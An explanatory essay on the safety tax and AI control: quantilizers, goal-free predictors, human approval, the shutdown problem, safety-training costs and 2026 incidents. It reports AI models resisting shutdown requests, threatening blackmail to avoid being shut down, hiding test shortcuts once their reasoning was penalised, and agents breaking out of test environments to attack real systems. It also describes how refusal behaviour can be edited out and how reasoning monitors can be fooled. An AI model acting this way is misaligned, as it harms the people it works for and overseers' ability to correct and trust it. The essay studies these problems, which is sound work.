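In the table, q = 0.1 works well because it nearly doubles the usefulness while keeping the risk at 1 per cent or less. The trade-off is worse for harder tasks. If only one human plan in a million would stop a new kind of attack, q has to be about one in a million to make success likely. The bound then rises to 1,000, which gives no protection when the worst possible cost is 1. The guarantee is therefore strongest for tasks that people already do fairly well and weakest for those that seem to need a superhuman system.

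The essay *Quantilizers and Generative Models* comes to a similar conclusion about quantilizers built from language models. A model that writes down what a typical good person would do is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Selection also takes a lot of computation, because finding a plan in the top thousandth means generating about a thousand plans and discarding nearly all of them. The essay suggests that developers would probably gain more from a bigger model. One commenter replied that a quantilizer only has to be safer than a system that always picks the highest-scoring plan, not safer than the model it draws from.

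The bound also assumes that the trusted distribution is trustworthy. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares such a distribution to a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, where a random pick is very likely safe, but asks where such distributions would come from. A language model meant to imitate a good person may imitate someone who only believes he is good. Under stronger selection, it may imitate a deceptive AI posing as a brilliant biologist.

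Another assumption is that hidden harms and hidden benefits don't cancel out. Suppose half the plans have a hidden benefit of 100 and the other half a hidden harm of 100. The distribution looks safe because the average is zero, but a quantilizer with q = 0.5 might keep only the harmful half. Carey shows that the guarantee needs a limit on how far the usefulness score can underestimate a plan.

Finally, the bound applies only to a single choice. If a system makes ten choices with q = 0.1 each time, a particular sequence can become ten billion times as likely as under the trusted distribution. Applying the method once to whole ten-step plans keeps the factor at ten, but the system then has to plan everything in advance. This is a serious drawback for agents, which may take thousands of steps and have to react to what they find.

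Carey tested quantilizers in three small computer games with badly chosen scores. In one, a car was meant to reach a finish line but earned points for being far to the right, so a system that maximised points stayed on the right-hand hill. Quantilizers did better than maximisers at the intended task in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation of human players in only one and did somewhat worse in the other two. One of those two was a pinball game, the only game of the three for which the theory gives a guarantee. How to train a quantilizer is still an open problem, according to a comment in Forethought's newsletter.

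Shah and colleagues expect that making a system optimise less hard in general would have a "significant performance cost", because it restricts all of the system's planning. An alternative is to train with a short horizon, so that each action is rewarded only for its near-term results. Suppose a system writes tests for a program and then writes the program. If training rewards it whenever the program passes, it may learn to write easy tests. With a short horizon, its reward for the tests depends only on how an overseer judges their quality, so writing easy tests doesn't earn it more reward later. Shah and colleagues report that this can prevent such multi-step cheating without harming performance over short periods. The likely drawback is that the system won't learn long-term strategies whose value the overseer can't see.

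### Systems without goals and systems with one job

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing a system's goals instead of weakening its pursuit of them. The paper argues that people can lose control of a system only if it has intelligence, goals and the means to affect the world, so removing any one of these should prevent most such cases. The proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence but have no goals, and it could only estimate how likely statements are to be true.

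An ordinary language model learns to imitate people, whose writing is full of aims and deceptions, and later training rewards it for answers that people like. The Scientist AI's training data would instead present most texts as claims. For example, a manufacturer's statement that its drug is safe would be recorded as something the manufacturer wrote, not as a fact. The system would then estimate whether the drug is safe, treating its safety as one possible explanation of what people have written about it.

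The system's developers would also never reward it for what happens after it gives an answer. A forecaster rewarded for correct predictions might learn that predicting a bank's collapse can cause it. Training on a fixed set of past data doesn't teach the system this, though it can still predict that announcing a collapse would start a panic.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turn this into a mathematical argument:

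probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Some of the possible predictors that fit the training data equally well would be dangerous. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of fit, and C is the most that training can multiply this share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability of training producing a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a harmful scheme would need many false answers that are consistent with each other, which rarely happens by accident. They expect C to be small because training never rewards a predictor for its effects on the world.

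These are reasonable arguments, but nobody has measured C or R for a real system, so the theorem mainly shows what would have to be true for the guarantee to hold. The plan also lacks a finished method for labelling the data. The guarantee covers only harmful aims that arise inside the predictor, not mistakes or misuse, such as a terrorist asking for help with a pathogen. For dangerous questions, the system would estimate the harm of answering and give no answer if the estimate exceeded a set limit.

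This design mainly gives up the ability to act. A Scientist AI could work out which patch would repair the hospital's network, but somebody else would have to install it. In research this may be a small loss, since the system could still propose hypotheses and experiments for scientists to carry out. The loss is much larger when an attack is spreading and the response has to be quick.

Users can make a system that only answers questions act like an agent. Bengio and colleagues describe how someone could repeatedly ask the system what an agent with a certain goal would do next, and have a simple program carry out the answers. This restores much of an agent's usefulness and much of its danger. One advantage remains because the goal is written in a program that people can inspect.

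A compromise is to let an ordinary agent act and use the Scientist AI to check it. In an example from *AI Safety* (2026), an agent proposes to deploy a software patch, and the Scientist AI first estimates the likely benefits and harms and how uncertain they are. Bengio and colleagues say the checking system has to be at least as capable as the agent, or the agent may evade its checks. The safety tax is then mostly the expense and delay of running a second powerful system, not a loss of skill.

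*Narrow systems* keep their goals but can work in only one field. A developer can train such a system on limited data, or give it only the controls it needs, such as those of a car or a laboratory robot. A self-driving car with no other skills is unlikely to plan a takeover. But Bengio and colleagues warn that several narrow systems might collude, and narrowness does little to prevent misuse within a system's own field. A model limited to biology could still help someone design a virus. Narrow systems also lack breadth, which matters most for problems that involve several fields. Stopping an epidemic, for example, takes some knowledge of virology, manufacturing, transport and politics, so people would have to connect the work of several systems themselves.

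### Waiting for a person to approve

Another option is to let a general system propose any action but carry it out only after a person agrees. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains that the software around a language model can include such approval checkpoints. The model plans, the software turns its output into actions, and the checkpoints determine how much the agent can do alone. Developers can add or remove them without retraining the model.

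The main drawback of limiting a system's autonomy is that its work takes longer. Suppose an agent needs 400 steps to clean up a hacked network and takes five seconds over each, or about 33 minutes in total. If a technician spends two minutes checking each step, the job takes nearly 14 hours. An AI-assisted attacker who doesn't wait for human checks has a large advantage over such a defender. Mythos Preview built its first working exploit from a Firefox patch in just under an hour.

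Delay is worst when the damage grows by itself. If the number of infected computers doubles every minute, a ten-minute wait for approval multiplies it by about a thousand. Adding reviewers stops helping once they have to agree with each other. Reid and colleagues list oversight that "saturates faster than humans can intervene" among the dangers of systems in which many agents work together.

People can reduce the delay by requiring approval for fewer steps. If only ten of the 400 steps could do serious damage, checking those ten adds 20 minutes, and the whole job takes under an hour. People can also give approval in advance. A hospital might let its system disconnect any infected computer at once, since a technician can reconnect it later, but require permission before the system deletes data or touches equipment that keeps patients alive. The system then keeps most of its speed on steps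 that are easy to undo. Both methods depend on someone sorting the steps correctly beforehand, which is difficult when several harmless steps add up to a harmful one.

Approval also does little good if the technician can't tell why the system proposed a step. Many AI systems write out their reasoning for people to read, but this takes time and computing power. The Scientist AI would involve the same trade-off. It could answer in a single quick calculation, without an explanation, or it could take longer and give one that people can check. To do that, it would propose intermediate statements, estimate how likely each is to be true, and combine the results.

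Requiring a system to reason readably doesn't always weaken it, because working through a problem in steps can improve the answer. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a mathematical conjecture, where a good proof sketch can justify much more confidence than an immediate guess. Readability conflicts with performance when a system could do just as well without words. Agents that work together might save time by exchanging compressed messages that no person understands, and Reid and colleagues warn that communication between agents can drift in that direction. A developer who insists on plain language would then have to accept slower work. Bengio and colleagues also acknowledge that a system could hold beliefs that never appear in its explanations, even in plain language.

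### Why a goal gets in the way of shutdown

A big advantage of a stop button is that it need not slow the system down until someone presses it. The EU's AI Act requires a stop button or "a similar procedure" for high-risk systems (Perez, 2026, *The Law of Stop*). Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off, doesn't deceive them, and helps keep the means of correction working.

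The difficulty is that a system usually achieves less of its goal once it is off. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved a theorem about this, which Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains and criticises. Suppose that someone will press the button with probability g if the system leaves it alone, and with a lower probability f if the system interferes. Let U be the value to the system of what happens if it stays on, and P the value of what happens if it goes off. The expected values are:

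- leaving the button alone: gP + (1 − g)U
- interfering: fP + (1 − f)U

Subtracting the first from the second gives the system's gain from interfering, (g − f)(U − P). Since g is larger than f, the gain is positive whenever U is larger than P. With U = 100, P = 20, g = 0.5 and f = 0.1, leaving the button alone is worth 60 and interfering is worth 92. If P is larger than U, the same reasoning leads the system to press the button itself. The system is indifferent between being shut down and continuing only when U and P are equal.

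The formula also shows why the problem can get worse as systems improve. A more capable system achieves more in the time it has, which makes U larger. A system that plans further ahead counts more of the work that a shutdown would prevent. These changes make a system more useful for long projects, but they also increase what it gains by interfering with a shutdown.

A developer could make U and P equal by compensating the system for being switched off, but only if the compensation were exactly right in every situation. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves more generally that no single reward score can make a system that maximises it meet all of the usual conditions for corrigibility in every situation of a broad class. The paper proposes using several scores in strict order, so that the system considers its task only after it has satisfied the safety goals. The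 drawback is that even the smallest gain in safety then outweighs any gain in the task. Such a system might spend hours making sure its stop button works when its owner would prefer that it work on the task.

Thorstad thinks Thornley's argument overlooks what a system can learn from a request to stop. If people urgently ask a system to shut down, it has good evidence that carrying on could do serious harm. A system that cares about avoiding harm would then value staying on less, and might well prefer to stop. It might also dislike disobedience in itself, whereas Thornley assumes that a system cares only about what happens next and not about whether it tampered with the shutdown button. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

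This is a good reply for a system whose aims are roughly right. Thorstad adds that a system can fall short of what people want and still care enough to avoid causing a catastrophe after a clear warning. But people need a stop button most when training has gone badly wrong, and a system that doesn't care about their wishes won't learn much from hearing them. So the disagreement is mostly about how badly wrong a system's aims are likely to be.

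Some designs try to make a system indifferent to how long it runs. Thorstad describes work by Carissa Cullen and colleagues, who trained agents to collect coins in simple grid games. An agent could delay its own shutdown by moving onto a certain square. One game lasts two steps, or five with the delay. An ordinary agent delays shutdown and collects both coins. An agent with Cullen's training chooses the short game half the time, because the training teaches it to have no preference between lengths. It still collects as many coins as it can in the time it gets.

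Thorstad considers this a major drawback because more time is often worth having. If the longer game offered 1,000 coins, the neutral agent would still pass them up half the time. With only two possible lengths, it loses at most half of what it could have collected, but there is no limit on how many coins that could be. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness leaves out this loss, because it compares an agent with the best possible one over the same length of time.

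### Whether current systems stop when told to

The best-known experiment on this subject, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, gave 13 models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that the three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and Grok 4, found a way to continue in 88 to 95 per cent of attempts. Telling the models to allow the shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent or less for o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. A team at Google DeepMind later gave three leading models clearer instructions, and the resistance disappeared. Thorstad therefore hesitates to treat the experiment as strong evidence that models resist shutdown when the request and the reasons for it are clear.

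Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, ran a much larger test on newer models. They took recordings of programming work, inserted a request to stop at various points, and asked seven models how they would continue. The models could check a digital signature to see whether the request came from their operator. Across 63,000 tests, the models failed to comply in 0.8 to 3.6 per cent of cases, depending on the type of task. The highest failure rate was 11.7 per cent, for the open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B.

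Some models carried on after confirming that the request to stop was genuine. The most common explanations were that the request looked suspicious or that the task came first, although many responses gave no explanation. One model, warned that it had used 95 per cent of its budget and told to stop at once, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". This looks more like eagerness to finish than a plan to survive. But the models only proposed their next step and could not affect a real machine, so the test is weak evidence of what a more determined system would do.

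The same researchers also ran the test without signatures. On one set of tasks, non-compliance rose from 11.7 to 47.5 per cent for Qwen and from zero to 23 per cent for Claude Fable 5. They then hid false requests to stop, which the models should have ignored, in files the models had to read. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had mostly obeyed genuine requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 false ones. Fable 5 stopped for one and Qwen for none.

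An attacker could exploit a system that stops too readily by planting a stop message during an emergency, so obedience alone can make a defender weaker. Signatures reduce this conflict because they let the system obey its operator and ignore everyone else. They take little time to check and remove none of the system's skills, so they are among the safety measures that weaken a system least.

Stopping a system takes more than a system that is willing to be stopped. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security test broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Perez, Hugging Face halted the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents. An owner can't use a stop button without knowing which system to stop. Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents in which AI caused harm,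 and they found no stop in about 80 per cent. In incidents where agents were involved and a stop was possible, mostly the technical means were missing.

### Safe even with unlimited power

Yudkowsky's ideal is a system that developers would not need to stop. Arbital's *Omnipotence test for AI safety* asks developers to imagine that their system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome it chooses. If it would then do something terrible, only ignorance or weakness prevents it from doing so now, and the developers should treat this as a bug even if they never expect the system to have such power. The entry compares this to a rocket program that would make the engines explode if four planets lined up. Engineers would fix the program even if the planets were not due to line up for another hundred years.

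The test rules out safety plans that depend on guesses about what a system can't do. A pause button, for example, works only if programmers have time to press it. A design that passes the test would detect when it had gained an ability nobody had checked, and would pause by itself until someone approved. Arbital also recommends listing the kinds of plan a system may use, rather than those it may not, so that plans made possible by new abilities aren't allowed by default. Physical barriers, such as a metal cage that blocks radio signals, are useful only as a second line of defence.

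A system doesn't have to be weak to pass the test, and some designs that rely on weakness do poorly on it. A narrow system may well fail because its safety depends on what it can't do. Step-by-step approval fails if a clever enough system could mislead the person who approves the steps. A quantilizer does better because new powers would not add strange plans to its trusted distribution, but the same protection excludes strange plans that might have been brilliant.

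In the discussion under the entry, Paul Christiano objected that the test is stricter than necessary. He was thinking of a world with many AI systems, or of one system made of many parts that check each other. He thought it would be nice, but very ambitious, for everything to stay safe when one part became all-knowing and the others did not. He didn't expect such large gaps to develop unnoticed, and thought developers could say fairly precisely how large a gap would be safe. The reply was that developers should then build the system to detect when one part gets too far ahead, and to limit that part or shut down.

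Christiano's position resembles ordinary engineering, in which a bridge has to carry a stated load plus a margin, not an infinite load. It depends on predicting the load. Software security is a discouraging example, because Mythos Preview closed the gap between fixing flaws and exploiting them so quickly. The proposed reply also has a weakness, because a part that is far ahead of the others may be able to hide its lead. Still, a check for sudden gains takes little effort, and developers can add one without accepting the whole test.

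Li, Feng and Sun (2026) argue in *AI Safety Requires Effective Controllability* that alignment is necessary but not sufficient, because training makes good behaviour more likely without giving anyone the power to intervene in a particular case. They want people to be able to reliably stop, overrule, redirect or restrict a running system, without making it less useful when nobody intervenes. In their experiments, existing safety tools only slightly reduced how often agents continued tasks they should have abandoned.

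Yudkowsky would agree that a system needs more than one safeguard, but he puts the system's own aims first and outside controls second. Li, Feng and Sun want the controls to work whatever the system's aims are. Outside controls have the practical advantage that people can test them today, while nobody can test a system's aims by giving it unlimited power and watching what it does. But outside controls work equally well for anyone who gains control of them. If a thief steals the operator's signing key, a perfectly controllable system will obey the thief unless its own aims lead it to refuse.

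## Training good behaviour and what it costs in ability

Developers have to train a system to refuse a thief's orders. For a language model, they usually do this safety training after the model has learned from a huge collection of text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they collect example conversations, such as a request for help with a burglary followed by a polite refusal, and adjust the model's parameters to make such answers more likely. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own answers, people or another model score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more common.

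Both methods are meant to change how the model tends to behave without removing its knowledge or abilities. It should still explain to a nurse how flu spreads, but refuse to help anyone start an outbreak.

Some experiments suggest that safety training mainly changes a model's disposition. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that ten examples were enough to make a model refuse harmful requests effectively. Ten examples can't teach a model what is harmful, so it must have known most of that already. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) used a technique that stops a model from refusing. It finds a single direction in the model's internal activity that goes with refusing and edits the parameters to remove it, which leaves most of the model's abilities intact. This is less reassuring,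 because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same.

For safety training, the safety tax is a simple subtraction, with the same tests used both times:

safety tax = performance before safety training − performance after it

If a model scores 63 before safety training and 56 after, the tax is 7 points. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "will inevitably" cause, but the loss should be measured rather than assumed, because the tax can be zero, or negative if the training improves the model.

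### Losses that one score can hide

A model can become less useful in at least three ways, and each needs its own test. It may reason less well and give wrong answers to maths problems it used to solve. It may refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer program. Or it may give the same answers as before but take longer, because it first writes an assessment of whether the request is dangerous.

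A maths test detects only a loss of reasoning ability. A model could get full marks and still refuse to discuss overdoses with a pharmacist. Another model might pass the test and answer the pharmacist but write 30 per cent more text each time, which would raise the cost of running a service from $1,000 a day to $1,300.

Some of these problems are also easier to remedy than others. A pharmacist who gets a refusal can explain the question or ask again, and a hospital with enough money can pay for a slower model. Neither can do much about a model that no longer reasons well enough to detect that two drugs interact.

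Some methods instead cost the developer money. Longer training is a one-time expense, but making every answer longer adds an expense for as long as people use the model.

### What safety training does to reasoning

The largest measured losses are in reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied three such models, each with 32 billion parameters and all built from the same ordinary model. They tested each one before and after training it five times over on the same 1,000 safety examples.

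The paper compares two sets of training examples. In DirectRefusal, which was created for the study, each harmful question comes with a short, fixed piece of reasoning and a refusal. In SafeChain, the reasoning is long and specific to each question. The figures below are for the model s1.1-32B. The first three columns give the percentage of correct answers on a mathematics competition (AIME), graduate-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of maths problems (MATH500). The last column gives the percentage of 1,000 harmful prompts that received a harmful answer.

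| Version of the model | AIME | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered the model's score by 30.9 points, leaving it worse at these tests than before it was trained to reason. SafeChain lowered the score by only 7.1 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the prompts. The table also shows the reverse trade-off, since reasoning training had more than tripled the rate of harmful answers.

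The other two models each lost about 15 points on the science questions after DirectRefusal. SafeChain lowered the score of one of them, a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, by only 1 point, but it reduced that model's harmful answers only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. The third model, LIMO, lost 8 points after SafeChain and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5 to 30.5 per cent, so a larger loss of ability doesn't always bring more safety.

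Part of the loss may come from a change in how long the models reason. The s1.1 models learned to reason at length from only about 1,000 examples, so another 1,000 examples of very brief reasoning could easily teach them to stop early on everything. If so, the models may still have the ability but use it less. That would make the damage easier to repair, though users would still get wrong answers until then.

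"Harmful" is also a broad category in this experiment. One of the harmful questions that Huang and colleagues print asks for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word. Answering it adds to the harmful score just as helping a poisoner would, so the 60.4 per cent doesn't mean the model gave dangerous help that often.

### Making the loss smaller

Xie and colleagues suspected that the damage came from training a model on text it had not written. Developers often take safety examples from a different model, whose style of reasoning may be quite different. Xie and colleagues therefore asked the model to put each example into its own words, then trained it on the rewritten versions. When a rewritten version rambled or commented on the task, they used the original text instead.

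Researchers gave a 7-billion-parameter version of s1.1 safety training with three sets of examples. Before this training, the model averaged 57.8 per cent on four reasoning tests and gave safe answers to 38.3 per cent of harmful prompts on three safety tests.

| Safety examples | Reasoning, original text | Reasoning, rewritten text | Safe answers, original text | Safe answers, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
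| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

With DirectRefusal, rewriting cut the loss in reasoning ability from 39.3 points to 9.1 and lowered safety by about 3 points. Rewriting helped much less with STAR-1, which had reduced reasoning ability less to begin with. In further experiments, the model lost more reasoning ability the further its training data moved it from its original style, which supports the explanation.

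The safety scores may overstate how safe the models are, though. The models trained on R1-ACT scored 98.4 on three safety tests, but on a fourth they still gave harmful answers to about 40 per cent of the prompts, with or without rewriting.

Another approach changes the training steps instead of the examples. Training moves a model's parameters a little at a time, in a direction calculated to improve its score. A step that makes the model safer may also move it in a direction that makes it worse at maths. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, remove that part of the step. If g is the planned safety step and u is a direction of length one that matters for general ability, the corrected step is:

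g′ = g − (g · u)u

If a model has only two parameters, and g is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0), then g · u is 3 and the corrected step is (0, 4). The model still moves 4 units in the direction that affects only safety, but it does not move in the direction that affects maths. A real model has billions of parameters and many abilities to protect, so the method estimates several directions like u from a small collection of general tasks and recalculates them as training goes on.

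When Sun and colleagues used the correction in standard two-stage safety training, the average improvement over the original model rose from 34.0 to 42.7 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 19.7 to 33.0 per cent for Llama3.1-8B. These averages combine safety tests with tests of general ability, so they show a better overall result but not how much general ability the models still lose in training.

In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the correction only when the safety step would harm reasoning. Otherwise they keep the whole step. They also train on safety and reasoning tasks together, and reward the model for giving useful advice along with a refusal. They report better safety and fewer needless refusals, with no loss of general reasoning, in models from 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-R1.

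Both corrections are mathematically justified only for very small steps, and they protect only the abilities the developer thought to include. If the developer includes only maths and programming, the model may still get worse at translation. This risk is realistic because earlier work covered by *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* found that reinforcement learning from human preferences had made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and answering general questions.

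### Good examples from the start

Developers can also influence a model's disposition before the usual safety training begins. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch to test whether a model's behaviour depends on the discussion of AI in its training text. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on text with most discussion of AI filtered out. Two more received the ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in one case and badly in the other.

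They then put each model in more than 4,000 imagined situations and had it choose between a good and a bad action. In one, an AI designing its successor could either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to the AI's own values. The second column below is for situations that the artificial documents also covered, and the third is for situations they did not.

| What the model read | Bad choices, familiar situations | Bad choices, new situations |
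|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Filtering changed the disposition somewhat here, although O'Brien and colleagues had suspected that it can remove knowledge but not a disposition. Adding good examples changed the disposition far more.

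Average scores across seven tests of general ability fell by at most 4 points. Much of the benefit remained after later training. After the same fine-tuning, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read the good examples made bad choices 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the model that had read ordinary text. Developers may not need to retrain from scratch, because adding the documents only in the last tenth of pretraining produced most of the improvement.

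This trade-off is worthwhile if the result holds for larger models. But choosing the better of two written options is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and a model trained on thousands of documents about each situation may just have learned which option people want. The result for new situations makes plain memorisation unlikely, but it doesn't show what the model would do with real tools and something to gain.

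### Who pays for refusals

Most studies of the tax use maths and science questions, which models rarely refuse to answer. Yoon and colleagues instead used harmless questions that sound dangerous. They compared answers from four open models, with 27 billion to 72 billion parameters, before and after the refusal direction was removed. They used another model to judge which answer was more helpful, and measured the tax as the share of comparisons that the edited model won.

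The study covered English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. The models generally lost more ability in the other five languages than in English, and speakers of most of those languages also got less protection from harmful answers. Even in Chinese, where safety improved nearly as much as in English, most of the models lost more ability.

A small loss of ability sometimes meant that the safety behaviour was not working reliably. Qwen3 seemed to lose very little ability for speakers of some languages, but only because its safety behaviour often failed to start in those languages.

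Refusals explained most of the loss on the hardest set of questions. On the other two sets, the models refused only slightly more often than their edited versions, but the judge still preferred the edited versions, mainly because safety training had left the original models' answers with fewer practical steps and less coverage of the subject. A company that only counts refusals will miss this loss, and a user who gets a polite but vague answer may not notice it either.

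The edited models only approximate models that never had safety training, and the editing could have changed other things. Still, if a company measures the ability lost to safety training only in English, it will probably underestimate the loss for many of its users.

### What is known about the leading models

Outsiders can't repeat these comparisons on the best closed models, because companies don't share the versions from before safety training. Apart from the largest model in *SAVeR²*, all the measurements so far come from open models with at most 72 billion parameters. Many of those models also had far less reasoning training than leading models get, which may make their abilities easier to disrupt. A 30-point loss in a small model trained for ten minutes on crude refusals is therefore poor evidence of how much safety training weakens Claude or Gemini.

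There are signs that safety training weakens leading models much less. For example, Claude Opus 5 leads on a demanding software benchmark, which would be surprising if safety training had badly damaged its reasoning. The model might have done even better without the training.

Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026) describes an experiment in which Claude worked without supervision to train models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and violations of privacy. Working on one kind at a time, it searched the literature, proposed methods and data, and trained a model. For all ten, it found changes that improved scores on public tests without reducing the model's capabilities.

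The strength of this evidence depends on the tests. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and warn that safety and ability scores can both improve while the qualities they are meant to measure remain uncertain. One analysis they cite found that 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks no longer separated the best models well. If a model scores 99 per cent both before and after safety training, the test may be too easy to reveal a loss of ability. In another review they cite, only 16 per cent of 445 articles on benchmarks used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results, so many reported differences of a point or two could be due to chance.

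### Whether good behaviour carries over

Training that barely reduces a model's ability is of little use if the good behaviour disappears in situations the training didn't cover. Anthropic ran into this problem with its Claude 4 models. In one of its tests, a model working for a fictional company read in company emails that an employee planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

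Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace this mostly to a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of conversations, while the test had it use tools. They think that in this unfamiliar setting, the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. The model behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, which is some evidence for this explanation.

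Researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of situations very similar to the tests, with answers in which the AI behaved well. This reduced bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the answers also explained why the choice was right, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1 per cent.

A set of much less similar examples worked just as well with one twenty-eighth of the data. In each, a person facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the AI gives a careful answer based on Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The result depended mostly on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out the last step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 per cent.

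The model trained on advice also did best on a broader audit of its behaviour, where training on close copies of the test helped much less. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such copies, almost never used blackmail in the test, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Training on the test is therefore risky, because the developer loses a warning sign while the underlying fault remains.

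In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving well reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. This agrees with what Tice and colleagues found in much smaller models, which makes both results more believable.

Kutasov and colleagues write that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating, and that they don't fully understand why the methods work. Their tests measure behaviour, so they don't show how much the extra training reduces a model's ability.

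Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) gave a less encouraging summary in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside its models. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier experiments, which include both a method that generalized and one that hardly did. But Anthropic had applied the successful methods to every production model since Opus 4.5, so the team had more than a year of experience with them by then.

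### When a penalty hides the behaviour

Training can also teach a model to stop mentioning what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes an example that Google found while developing its Gemini models. In one training run, Google accidentally let a penalty for shortcuts apply to the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. A shortcut is a way to get a high score without doing the task properly, such as changing a test so that a faulty program passes it.

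With the penalty, the shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. Anyone who read only the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. Google gives this result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The usual measures of the safety tax would not include this loss. The model might solve as many problems as before, refuse no more requests and work just as fast, while its overseers become less able to see what it is doing. As with training on close copies of a test, what overseers can see improves more than the behaviour itself.

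Written reasoning may become less informative even without such mistakes. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is one reason Lindsey's team now prioritises methods that examine a model's internal activity directly. If those methods work, developers could check a disposition without relying on the model's own account of it.

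### Break-ins during security tests

In the summer of 2026, several models broke into real computer systems while companies were testing the models' hacking skills. The testers wanted the models to have those skills but to use them only on practice systems.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three such incidents involving Claude models. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company had switched off its usual cyber safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in another organisation's test environment had left the models connected to the internet. By September, Anthropic had found a fourth.

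The models had some excuse, since the testers had told them they were in a simulation. But in its September assessment, Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to hide anything in the four cases.

The AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after testers had given it access to the internet. Because the access was deliberate, this case is harder to blame on a faulty connection. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

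The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents involved far more systems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated it and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unapproved message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. This was misalignment rather than misuse, because no person had asked them to attack the company.

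Weaker models could not have done this damage, but they would also have been less useful to defenders, and a test that keeps a model from hacking can't measure how well it hacks. The testers needed a model that could break into the practice network but would stop when it saw signs that the network was real. Judging by these incidents, safety training had left the skill in place but had not reliably produced the judgement to stop. We can't tell from the incidents how often models in the same position behave well.

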